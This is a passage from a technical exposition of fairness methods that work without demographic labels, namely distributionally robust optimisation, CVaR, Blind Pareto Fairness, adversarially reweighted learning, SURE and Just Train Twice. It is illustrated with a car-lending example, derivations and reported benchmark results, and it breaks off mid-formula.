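The next step is to define a set of alternative populations. Each one, $Q$, is a reweighted version of the training population $P$. An example with a weight of 2 is twice as common in $Q$ as in $P$, and one with a weight of 0 is absent. Writing the weight as $dQ/dP$, Hashimoto and colleagues measure how far $Q$ is from $P$ by the chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between the weights and 1:

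$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2 dP.$$

The set contains every $Q$ with a divergence of at most $r$, called the radius. Training then looks for the model with the lowest loss on the worst population in this set:

$$\min_\theta R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r), \qquad R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\, D(Q\|P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

Here $\ell(\theta; Z)$ is the model's loss on an example $Z$. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ satisfies

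$$R_k(\theta) \le R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) \quad \text{when } r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2.$$

The bound holds because each such group is one of the alternative populations. If a group makes up 20% of users and shares no examples with anyone else, weighting its members by 5 and everyone else by 0 turns $P$ into a population of that group alone. The worst loss across the alternative populations is therefore at least the group's own loss.

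For $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula gives a radius of 16, but 4 is enough. A group's density relative to the population, which acts as a weight on each example, is at most $1/\alpha = 5$. Hashimoto and colleagues allow for a deviation of 5 − 1 = 4 on every example. But weights must average 1, so at most a fifth of the population can have a weight of 5, in which case the rest have a weight of 0. The average squared deviation is then 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. In general, a radius of $1/\alpha - 1$ is enough, because weights that average 1 and never exceed $1/\alpha$ have an average square of at most $1/\alpha$, and their average squared deviation from 1 is their average square minus 1.

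The choice of radius matters because the worst-case loss can be as high as the mean loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can exceed the mean by up to two standard deviations at the smaller radius and four at the larger one. For a group of 5%, the radii are 19 and 361, and the limits rise to about 4.4 and 19 standard deviations. An unnecessarily large radius makes training protect against populations that no group of the chosen size could form.

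Searching through every possible population would be impractical, but the worst-case loss has an equivalent form, called its dual, that uses only the original data:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ C \left( \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+^2\big] \right)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+r}.$$

The expression $(x)_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training therefore ignores examples with losses below the cutoff $\eta$ and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. With a cutoff of 1, a loss of 0.8 contributes nothing, a loss of 2 contributes 1 and a loss of 4 contributes 9. Hashimoto and colleagues print a larger constant, $\sqrt{2r+1}$, which is more conservative than their definition of divergence requires. For $\alpha = 0.2$, their constant is 5.7, while $\sqrt{1+r}$ is 4.1 at the same radius and 2.2 at the smaller radius.

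A developer can fix a cutoff, minimise the squared excess with ordinary training software and then try other cutoffs. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no protected group's share will fall below $\alpha$. The required level depends on how users respond to poor service, which developers seldom know.

### A simulation and an autocomplete study

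Hashimoto and colleagues first tested DRO on artificial data with two groups of equal size. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was 50% accurate for the other. Average-loss training initially worked well for both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and on most runs the accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO, with a cutoff suited to $\alpha = 0.2$, kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%. When the minority was 1% of the data, DRO was still 75% accurate for it.

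Their second experiment tested autocomplete systems with human users. The team trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in either African American English or standard American English. For each of five mixtures of the two dialects, they trained one model with average loss and one with DRO, making ten in all. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of these models for autocomplete. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The study was designed to collect 1,000 survey responses, 50 for each combination of model and dialect.

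For African American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 and retention was 70% with average-loss training, compared with 4.0 and 85% with DRO. DRO slightly lowered both measures for standard American English. These figures come from a simulation based on the survey, not from following users over time. The team treated the yes-or-no answers as retention rates, estimated the rates for other dialect mixtures and calculated how the number of users would change from round to round. The workers also received a dialect at random, so the study measured how well the systems handled each dialect rather than how satisfied its speakers were.

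Under DRO, satisfaction was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one, which is unusual for a method that raises the worst-off group. Based on the workers' comments, Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that people valued correct completions of slang more than those of common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

### When the guarantee says little

The bound is tight when everyone in the worst-off group has a similar loss. If 80% of users have a loss of 0.2 and the other 20% form a group with a loss of 0.6, the worst-case loss for $\alpha = 0.2$ is 0.6, so lowering the worst-case loss also lowers that group's loss. The bound becomes loose when losses vary more within groups than between them.

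Yes-or-no decisions are a common case of this, because each decision is either right or wrong. The car lender's original model made 14 errors among 100 applicants in group A and 18 among 100 in group B. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the true share of each group, the radius is 1 and the worst-case error rate is 53%, compared with group B's actual 18%. The worst-case population gives extra weight to wrongly judged applicants from both groups, rather than to group B as a whole. Mislabelled examples can loosen the bound further. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans and admissions.

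Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the stronger result that if training counts errors directly, the worst-case error rate rises and falls with the overall error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Both measures therefore rank models in the same order. Suppose the lender compares a model that makes 16 errors in each group with one that makes 10 in group A and 20 in group B. The second model makes fewer errors overall, so its worst-case error rate is lower, at 51% rather than 53%. Training with DRO would select the second model even though it makes more errors in group B.

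Developers normally train classifiers with a smoother loss that also reflects how confident a wrong prediction was. Hu and colleagues showed that, with such a loss, DRO amounts to average-loss training with a steeper penalty for large losses. This can make the model more sensitive to outliers without improving its error rate on the worst-off group.

Their experiments support this. They tested linear models on eight datasets and measured the error rate under the least favourable mix of outcome classes, or of subcategories within them. DRO had a lower average error rate than average-loss training in only two of twelve comparisons. On the Adult census data, both methods scored 30.4%. A version of DRO that could reweight only whole classes reduced this to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. This version did well because its developers had specified which groups to guard,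 and a lender without group labels lacks that information.

Hashimoto and colleagues reply that the bound remains valid even when loose, and can be nearly exact for other losses. Their autocomplete study fits this argument because its models predicted words from two dialects with quite different patterns. Lending decisions, where chance affects who repays, are closer to the cases that concern Hu and colleagues.

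### Separating neglect from bad luck

Replacing the chi-square set with the exact set of groups that have a share of at least $\alpha$ tightens the bound. The worst-case loss is then the average loss among the fraction $\alpha$ of people with the highest losses, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the lender's original model and $\alpha = 0.5$, the 100 applicants with the highest losses include all 32 errors, so the bound is 32% instead of 53%. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that CVaR always lies between the worst group's loss and the chi-square bound.

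A high CVaR can still result from bad luck rather than neglect. Suppose all applicants are identical on paper and 20% default for unpredictable reasons. The best possible prediction is an 80% chance of repayment for everyone. With the standard logarithmic loss, people who default have a loss of 1.61 and people who repay have a loss of 0.22. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-off "group" is the people who defaulted, so CVaR is 1.61, although the model treats no identifiable group badly.

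Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this by considering only groups that differ in their features. Their method averages the loss over everyone with the same features before looking for the worst cases:

$$\inf_\eta \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; Z) \mid X] - \eta\big)_+\Big] + \eta \right\}.$$

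In the loan example, every applicant now has the same expected loss of 0.50, so the bound is also 0.50. Real applicants rarely have identical features, so the method assumes that similar people have similar expected losses and pools them. Duchi and colleagues report that the method performed well on unseen subpopulations in tests of language similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

This approach assumes that the same features predict the same outcomes in every group. That would be wrong for the lender whose applicants in group B had short credit histories but often repaid. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to allow for such differences, but the bound becomes looser as the possible differences grow. When the assumption does hold, a sufficiently flexible model trained on average loss can already make the best prediction for each set of features, so there is no conflict between groups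 to resolve. In that case, the method helps mainly when the model is too simple or has too little data.

### Blind Pareto Fairness

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) raise that objection in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* and therefore define groups by both features and outcomes. They also address another weakness of DRO. Because it ignores everyone whose loss is below the cutoff, it can make their predictions worse without helping anyone else. Blind Pareto Fairness (BPF) looks for a model that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model could improve results for one group without worsening them for another.

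BPF starts by giving every example the same weight. After each round of training, it raises the weights of examples with high losses, then rescales all the weights for the next round so that their average is $\alpha$. No weight may exceed 1 or fall below a small positive minimum, so every example still affects training. Martinez and colleagues prove that the worst case is always a split between the share $\alpha$ with the highest losses and everyone else, so the number of groups does not matter.

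They also prove that there is a limit to how small a group such methods can protect. Below a critical share, the best worst-case model gives every outcome the same probability for everyone. For the two standard losses they study, this share is

$$\alpha^{*} = |\mathcal{Y}| \; \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\min_y P(y \mid X)\Big],$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outcomes. In the example where everyone has an 80% chance of repaying, the critical share is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A hypothetical group of 40% could contain all the people who default and an equal number who repay. Nothing distinguishes them on paper, so the best prediction for that group is 50%, and the model must apply it to everyone.

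On the Adult data, the critical share is about 0.3. Black people make up 9.6% and Asian-Pacific Islanders 2.9%, so no useful model can have a worst-case guarantee for every group this small. Trying to provide one made results worse for both minorities. When Martinez and colleagues lowered the minimum share from 40% to 15%, BPF's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.5% for Black people and from 79.1% to 62.0% for Asian-Pacific Islanders. DRO did as well as BPF at 40% but worse at 15%, with accuracies of 57.0% and 55.5% respectively. At both settings, BPF also did better for these groups than a form of adversarial reweighting, in which a second network chooses the weights.

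### Setting the protected size

Li and colleagues argue that an organisation can estimate the size of a group without learning who belongs to it. Each person tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, says truthfully whether they are a member. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "member" for heads or "non-member" for tails. If a share $\beta$ of all answers is "member", the estimated group share is $2\beta - 1/2$. For example, if 35% of answers are "member", the group is estimated to be 20% of the people asked. No single answer reveals anyone's membership with certainty, but people still have to answer a question about it.

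Li and colleagues also question whether the examples with the highest losses should always get the most weight. Their method, Intrinsic Reweighting (IRW), is based on how the model would have to change to fit each example better. It gives more weight to examples whose changes are similar to those that would help the worst $\alpha$ share. They compared IRW with earlier methods on the Adult data and on predicting hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last row shows a method trained with the true group labels.

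| Method | Adult, overall accuracy | Adult, worst group | CelebA, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 76.3% | 69.7% | 52.2% | 45.9% |
| CVaR | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 64.8% |
| BPF | 82.1% | 76.9% | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| IRW | 84.4% | 79.8% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| With group labels | 85.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 91.6% |

On the Adult data, DRO was no more accurate overall than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone, which is correct for about 76% of people. IRW came close to the method with labels. The comparison omits average-loss training, so it does not measure how much any method improved on ordinary practice. The researchers also calculated $\alpha$ from the true labels. For Adult it was 4.8%, far below the critical share. At that value, exact worst-case training would give everyone a prediction of 50%. BPF and IRW may have done better because they stopped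 short of that solution, or because a fixed cut-off turned small differences in their predictions into correct decisions.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the size setting. If every individual has the same loss, every possible group has the same average loss. The paper's method, VFair, therefore reduces the standard deviation of losses while trying to keep the average loss as low as ordinary training would. It made regression models, which predict quantities, substantially fairer, but it usually did not help with classification. Evening out the losses changes a classifier's accuracy only if some predictions switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

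*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes another method, which learns from the data how to divide people into groups and trains a separate classifier for each. It aims to form groups so that none would do better with a shared model or with another group's classifier. Because the groups are learned, the guarantee does not automatically apply to groups defined by race or sex.

Guarding smaller groups also requires more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of software that runs AI agents, includes a general result that estimating CVaR to a given precision can take $1/\alpha$ times as many examples as estimating an ordinary average, or 20 times as many for a group of 5%. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives guarantees for performance on new data, which are tightest at $\alpha = 1$, where every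 subgroup has its ordinary weight. In its experiments, the setting with the tightest guarantee did not produce the best predictions, so a developer cannot choose $\alpha$ by looking for the tightest guarantee.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that sets of populations within a given distance are a poor match for fairness, whatever their size. These sets include populations whose features and outcomes have changed in ways unrelated to demographics, and the worst case may be one of them. The paper's method, STABLE, instead considers populations that differ in the proportions of the protected groups. This excludes the irrelevant changes but requires the developer to know who belongs to each group.

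## Reweighting regions where errors cluster

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) uses a second model to find the kinds of cases that the main model gets wrong, then gives those cases more weight in training. DRO also gives more weight to high losses, but wherever they occur, so a mislabelled record can get as much weight as a badly served applicant. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) proposed ARL in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* to focus on errors that have something in common.

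### Groups that a simple function can pick out

Suppose the car lender's model predicts default for many people with short credit histories who repaid. The lender does not know that most of them belong to group B, but it can describe them as "short history, repaid". Typing errors in its records also produce high model loss, but they affect applicants of every kind, so no short description covers the affected applicants.

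Lahoti and colleagues make this distinction precise with a concept from earlier work on calibration. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of functions that take a person's features $x$ and recorded outcome $y$ and return 0 or 1. A group $S$ is computationally identifiable if some function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ picks out exactly its members:

$$f(x,y)=1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (x,y)\in S.$$

The family of functions has to be simple for the definition to be useful. If it contained every possible function, one of them would pick out exactly the mistyped records, and those records would count as a group. Simple functions cannot do this, but they may also be unable to pick out a protected group. ARL therefore assumes that the neglected group has a simpler description than the noise.

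### The learner and the adversary

ARL alternates between two models. The learner predicts the outcome from the features, as in ordinary training. The adversary receives each example's features and true outcome and gives the example a score $f_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1. Neither model receives group labels. ARL converts the scores into weights, where $n$ is the number of examples:

$$\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

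The adversary adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the weighted loss as high as possible, and the learner adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make it as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the learner's prediction and $\ell$ is its loss. Without the division by the sum of the scores, the adversary could raise the weighted loss without limit by increasing every weight. Adding 1 ensures that every example contributes to the weighted loss.

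For example, among ten of the lender's past applicants, eight have a loss of 0.2 each, and the other two, who had short histories and repaid, have a loss of 1.2 each. The adversary gives each of the eight a score of 0.1 and each of the two a score of 0.6, so the scores add up to 2.

| | Eight ordinary cases | Two with short histories who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 0.2 | 1.2 |
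| Adversary's score | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 1 + 10 × 0.1/2 = 1.5 | 1 + 10 × 0.6/2 = 4 |
| Loss after the update | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The weighted loss is 8 × 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 4 × 1.2 = 12. Suppose the learner can reach the losses in the last row. Average-loss training would not make this change, because it raises the total unweighted loss from 4 to 4.2. ARL makes the change, because the weighted loss falls from 12 to 9.8. The adversary then scores the examples again using the new losses.

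Every example receives a weight of 1 plus an extra weight set by the adversary. The extra weights always average 1, so the total weights average 2. Dividing the objective by $n$ therefore gives the ordinary average loss plus an average weighted by the adversary. This makes ARL more cautious than DRO, which can ignore everyone whose loss is below its cutoff.

The adversary can be any trainable model, but a linear one worked best in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. It takes a weighted sum of the features and the outcome, then passes the sum through a curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. It can raise the scores of people who have short histories and repaid, but it has too few parameters to memorise individual records. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more flexible adversary can overfit to outliers. A referee for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published their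 paper, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, asked whether overfitting explained why the linear version worked best, and suggested plotting the regions that adversaries of different sizes find.

### Results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three public datasets. For Adult, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For LSAC, a set of law-school records, it was to predict whether a student passes the bar exam. For COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records, it was to predict rearrest within two years. They removed race and sex from the inputs and used them only to score the results. They chose each method's settings by overall performance, as a developer without group labels would have to do.

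They measured AUC separately for white and Black people, men and women, and the four combinations. For the car lender, group B's AUC would measure how reliably the model scores members who repay above members who default. The table shows the AUC of the worst-off group, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
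| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Weighting by true group | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Weighting by true group and outcome | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Parity method | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

Compared with average-loss training, ARL raised the worst group's AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 points on LSAC, and raised overall AUC by about a point on both. On COMPAS it lowered the worst group's AUC by 1.6 points, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as no notable difference. DRO did worse than ARL on all three datasets.

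The worst-off group was sometimes a white one. On LSAC it was white women, whose AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.799. On Adult, ARL raised the AUC of Black women, the smallest group, from 0.875 to 0.942. White men, whose AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881, then had the lowest AUC, so the change in the worst-group figure greatly understates how much Black women gained.

AUC also fails to detect when a model scores a whole group too low, because it depends only on the order of scores within a group. If the lender's model cut every group B score by 20 points, group B's AUC would stay the same, but far fewer of its members would qualify for a loan. These results therefore show better ranking within groups, but they don't show that decisions are more equal between groups.

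### Comparisons with methods that know the groups

Two rows of the table come from methods that use the true group labels to give rare groups more weight. If group B makes up 10% of the data, each of its members gets a weight of 10. ARL did better than both methods on Adult and LSAC, and worse than both on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues explain ARL's advantage by noting that it raises the weights of people for whom the model predicts poorly, while group weighting raises them for everyone in the group.

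Group labels can still be useful, but weighting by group size makes poor use of them. In another experiment, Lahoti and colleagues gave ARL's adversary the true group and outcome in place of the features. Worst-group AUC was 0.882 on Adult, 0.801 on LSAC and 0.681 on COMPAS, slightly better than ordinary ARL on the first two and clearly better on COMPAS.

The parity method in the table, Min-Diff, also needs group labels during training. It penalises differences between groups, and it reduced the gap in false-positive rates between men and women to between 0.02 and 0.05. The gap between races ranged from 0.01 to 0.19, depending on the dataset. On Adult, Min-Diff's AUC for the worst-off group was 0.835, 3.2 points below average-loss training. On LSAC, however, Min-Diff beat ARL. Lahoti and colleagues did not report ARL's gaps in false-positive rates, so the two methods can be compared on AUC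 but not on those gaps.

*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) compares the methods on parity. On COMPAS, ARL was the most accurate method tested, but another method came within 0.4% of its accuracy and had the best result on equalized odds. According to the paper, methods with ARL's goal may not compete well on parity measures because they do not aim for parity.

### Can the groups be predicted?

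Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL failed on COMPAS because the dataset's groups are not computationally identifiable and its outcome labels are noisy. To test identifiability, they trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and outcome. The model predicted race with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult and 0.61 on COMPAS.

Accuracy means little without the share of people who have the most common label, because a model can match that share by predicting the same label for everyone. Lahoti and colleagues do not report these shares, but they can be calculated from the public data.

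| Attribute | Accuracy | Share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adult, sex | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.61 | 0.51 or 0.60 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Black people make up just under 10% of the Adult data, so guessing "not Black" every time is about 90% accurate. In COMPAS, African Americans are about 51% of everyone in the file and 60% of the people who are either Black or white, so always guessing "Black" is about 51% or 60% accurate, depending on who is included. The model predicted race between 1 and 10 points better than guessing on COMPAS, and no better on Adult. Only sex on Adult was clearly predictable, which is unsurprising because the data list some people as "husband" or "wife".

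The LSAC figures were 0.94 for race and 0.58 for sex. Always guessing the larger group would also score 0.94 for race if Black students made up 6% of the data. For sex, it would score at least 0.50, so 0.58 is at most 8 points better. Yet women were part of the worst-off group on LSAC, and ARL improved their results.

Poor accuracy does not prove that a group is hidden, either. A model may give Black people a higher probability of being Black than it gives other people, without giving anyone a probability above 50%. AUC avoids this problem because random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the groups' sizes. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares three methods of estimating an unrecorded protected attribute. Their AUCs were 0.70 to 0.77 on Adult and 0.57 to 0.62 on COMPAS. This supports the claim that groups are harder to identify on COMPAS, although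 the gap is smaller than the one between 0.90 and 0.61.

A more direct test is to give the adversary the group labels. On COMPAS, adding them to the features and outcome raised worst-group AUC from 0.658 to 0.673, about the same as average-loss training. Then removing the features raised it to 0.681. Missing group information therefore explains part of the failure, but the features also seem to have made the adversary focus on unhelpful cases. Even the better result was only 0.7 points above average-loss training, so ARL had little to gain.

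One NeurIPS referee found the COMPAS result "not only surprising but also concerning", because prior records and arrests are known to reflect racial bias. If race is hard to identify even in this dataset, ARL may miss the relevant groups in many of the settings where people would want to use it. The meta-review called a clear explanation critically important. In the published version, Lahoti and colleagues say they believe the demographic signals in the data are too weak to predict the groups well, but they note that they did not study this formally.

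### Rare outcomes as another explanation

ARL's gains on Adult may have more to do with outcomes than with groups. In the data, 23% of people earn more than $50,000. Lahoti and colleagues found that ARL gave high weights to all of these people, including those the learner already classified correctly. Most weights were close to 1 or 4. When they varied the share of high earners among women in the training data, the weights shifted towards whichever outcome was rarer.

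The results for Black women suggest that including the outcome in the weighting matters a great deal. Their AUC was 0.875 with average-loss training and 0.883 when Lahoti and colleagues weighted examples by group alone. Weighting by group and outcome together raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. The published comparisons do not test weighting by outcome alone, which needs no group labels and no adversary, so they cannot show how much ARL's search for high-error regions added.

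A later rerun found almost no benefit from ARL. In their tests of VFair, which evens out individual losses, Wang and colleagues also trained ARL and an average-loss model on four datasets. Accuracy for the worst-off group differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the two. With and without ARL, it was 80.1% and 80.2% on Adult, 74.8% and 74.5% on the law-school data, and 63.3% and 63.2% on COMPAS. These three differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On Adult, the two models made the same prediction for about 97% of people.

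This was not an exact replication. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off, while AUC can improve through changes in ranking. They used an adversary with a hidden layer instead of a linear one. They also selected the version of each model whose average loss was closest to that of ordinary training, which limited how far ARL could depart from ordinary training. Still, a developer who wants to improve worst-group performance without worsening overall performance would face a similar limit, and under that limit ARL brought little improvement.

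### SURE: reweighting only significant regions

A linear adversary has to separate the model's mistakes from its correct predictions with a single boundary, which is difficult when several neglected groups lie in different parts of the data. *SURE* (Chakrabarti, 2023) proposes finding one high-error region at a time and ignoring any whose excess errors could be due to chance. Each region is a box, meaning a combination of ranges such as "aged under 25, with a credit history of less than two years".

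SURE first trains the model for a few passes through the data and divides the examples into those it classified wrongly and correctly. It then splits each feature into bins, with at least 30 examples of both kinds in each. Let $p_w$ be the share of all wrong examples that fall in a bin, $p_c$ the share of all correct ones, and $n_w$ and $n_c$ the total numbers of each. The bin counts as high-risk if

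$$p_w - p_c \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}.$$

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 400 people and right about 1,600. One income band contains 60 of the wrong cases (15%) and 80 of the correct ones (5%). The difference of 10 points is above its threshold of 3.7, so SURE treats the band as high-risk. Another band contains 36 of the wrong cases (9%) and 112 of the correct ones (7%). Its error rate of 24% is above the overall 20%, but the difference of 2 points is below its threshold of 3.1, so SURE doesn't treat it as high-risk.

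SURE merges the worst bin with any high-risk neighbours and keeps the feature whose merged range has the largest total excess. It then repeats the search among the people in that range to add another feature, usually stopping within three steps. Everyone in the resulting box gets more weight, including people the model classified correctly, so that the model can learn the local pattern as a whole. If the weights start at 1, the update gives people in the box twice the weight of everyone else. Training then resumes, and the next search may find a different box. If no region is significant, the weights don't change.

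The significance test offers less protection than it seems to, because SURE applies it many times. A bin with no real excess passes about 2.3% of the time, so among 100 independent such bins, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. The version of COMPAS that Chakrabarti used has 452 features. He notes that a developer could raise the threshold as the number of features grows, but he kept it fixed for simplicity.

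Chakrabarti tested SURE on artificial data with 2,500 majority examples and several subgroups of 200, each following a different pattern. He flipped 20% of the majority's labels, which creates about 500 errors that no model should try to fit. SURE had the best accuracy for the worst-off subgroup in most settings. ARL came closest with two subgroups that a single line could separate from most of the majority, and often did worse with four subgroups placed around the majority. In the four-group setting, 76% of the examples in SURE's boxes came from one subgroup, as did 91% of the misclassified examples in them.

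SURE also beat ARL and Blind Pareto Fairness on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, but these tests are weaker evidence of how it performs without group labels. Chakrabarti left race, sex and age group among the inputs without marking them as protected, so SURE could build boxes such as "sex is female" directly, and on COMPAS it did. The car lender could not do this for race because it has no race column. Chakrabarti also removed examples of the more common outcome until both were equally frequent, which eliminated the imbalance that may have helped ARL. SURE cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey.

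### Sharing weight between similar examples

Another way to keep isolated errors from attracting weight is to make each example's weight depend on its neighbours. In *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) link each example to those with the most similar gradients, meaning those that would change the model in similar ways. These gradients combine the model's internal features with the size of its error. The adversary then uses information from linked examples to set each weight. A mislabelled record has less influence if its neighbours are ordinary cases, and the method need not draw a firm boundary around any group.

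Luo and colleagues compared this graph method with ARL and DRO on three datasets. They measured AUC on COMPAS and on BNP, a set of insurance claims. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, they measured how often the correct diagnosis was among the model's top 20 predictions.

| Method | COMPAS, worst group | COMPAS, overall | BNP, worst group | BNP, overall | MIMIC-III, worst group | MIMIC-III, overall |
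|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.411 | 0.643 | 0.483 | 0.733 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| DRO | 0.442 | 0.561 | 0.491 | 0.686 | 19.7% | 22.6% |
| ARL | 0.443 | 0.562 | 0.489 | 0.688 | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| Graph method | 0.449 | 0.572 | 0.503 | 0.696 | 20.5% | 23.3% |

ARL and DRO performed almost equally throughout, unlike in Lahoti and colleagues' results. Every method slightly improved performance for the worst-off group but reduced overall performance by more. On COMPAS, every worst-group AUC was below 0.5, so for that group the models ranked people less accurately than random guessing would. Luo and colleagues used four of BNP's anonymised columns as protected attributes, so those results do not concern any known demographic group. They also used performance on the worst-off group in a validation set to decide when to stop training, which a developer without group labels could not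 do.

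## Using a first model's mistakes as group labels

Two-stage methods train one model, use its mistakes to define groups, and train a second model to do better on those groups. They resemble adversarial reweighting, but most of them fix the groups before the final training begins, while adversarial reweighting revises its weights throughout training. Researchers designed many of them for image and text classifiers that learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a classifier may recognise waterbirds by the water behind them and misclassify a duck on grass.

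### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest versions, known as JTT. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a set number of passes through the data, then stop.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. These examples form the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
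4. Train a new model on this set in the ordinary way.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ for examples in the error set and 1 for all others.

Stopping the first model's training early matters because a large network can eventually fit almost every training example, leaving few mistakes to use as group labels. After a few passes through the data, the model has often learned an easy shortcut and little else, so its mistakes are mainly examples where the shortcut fails.

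Suppose the car lender trains on 10,000 past loans, and the first model has mostly learned to associate living in North with repayment. It misclassifies 400 loans, many of them to people in South who repaid. If JTT repeats each of these loans 20 times, they make up 8,000 of the 17,600 examples in the new training set, and their share rises from 4% to 45%. Training then pushes the second model strongly toward using features other than district.

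Liu and colleagues examined the error set on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. About 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one of the same bird type and background lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups in the set therefore mattered more than the particular images, although only about a fifth of the set came from the worst-off group. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered accuracy by 6 points. These images fit the shortcut, but waterbirds were only 23% of the training data, so repeating them also corrected the shortage of waterbirds.

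Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when the team updated the set every 10 passes, 72.1% with updates every 20, 86.8% every 30, and 88.6% every 50. Liu and colleagues suspect that constant updating explains why CVaR training, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, did worse than JTT.

### A biased model, clusters and a worst-case split

Learning from Failure (LfF) deliberately trains its first model to be biased. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began with images of digits in which each digit had its own colour 99% of the time. A network trained to recognise the digit was 50.3% accurate on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. A network trained to recognise the colour lost almost no accuracy. They concluded that a correlated feature does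 harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, in which case the network learns it first.

LfF exaggerates this early preference. It trains two networks side by side, and the first uses a loss that multiplies each example's influence by $p_y^q$. Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and $q$ sets the strength of the effect. With $q=0.7$, an example at 90% keeps 93% of its influence, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. The first network therefore concentrates on the cases it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

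$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D},$$

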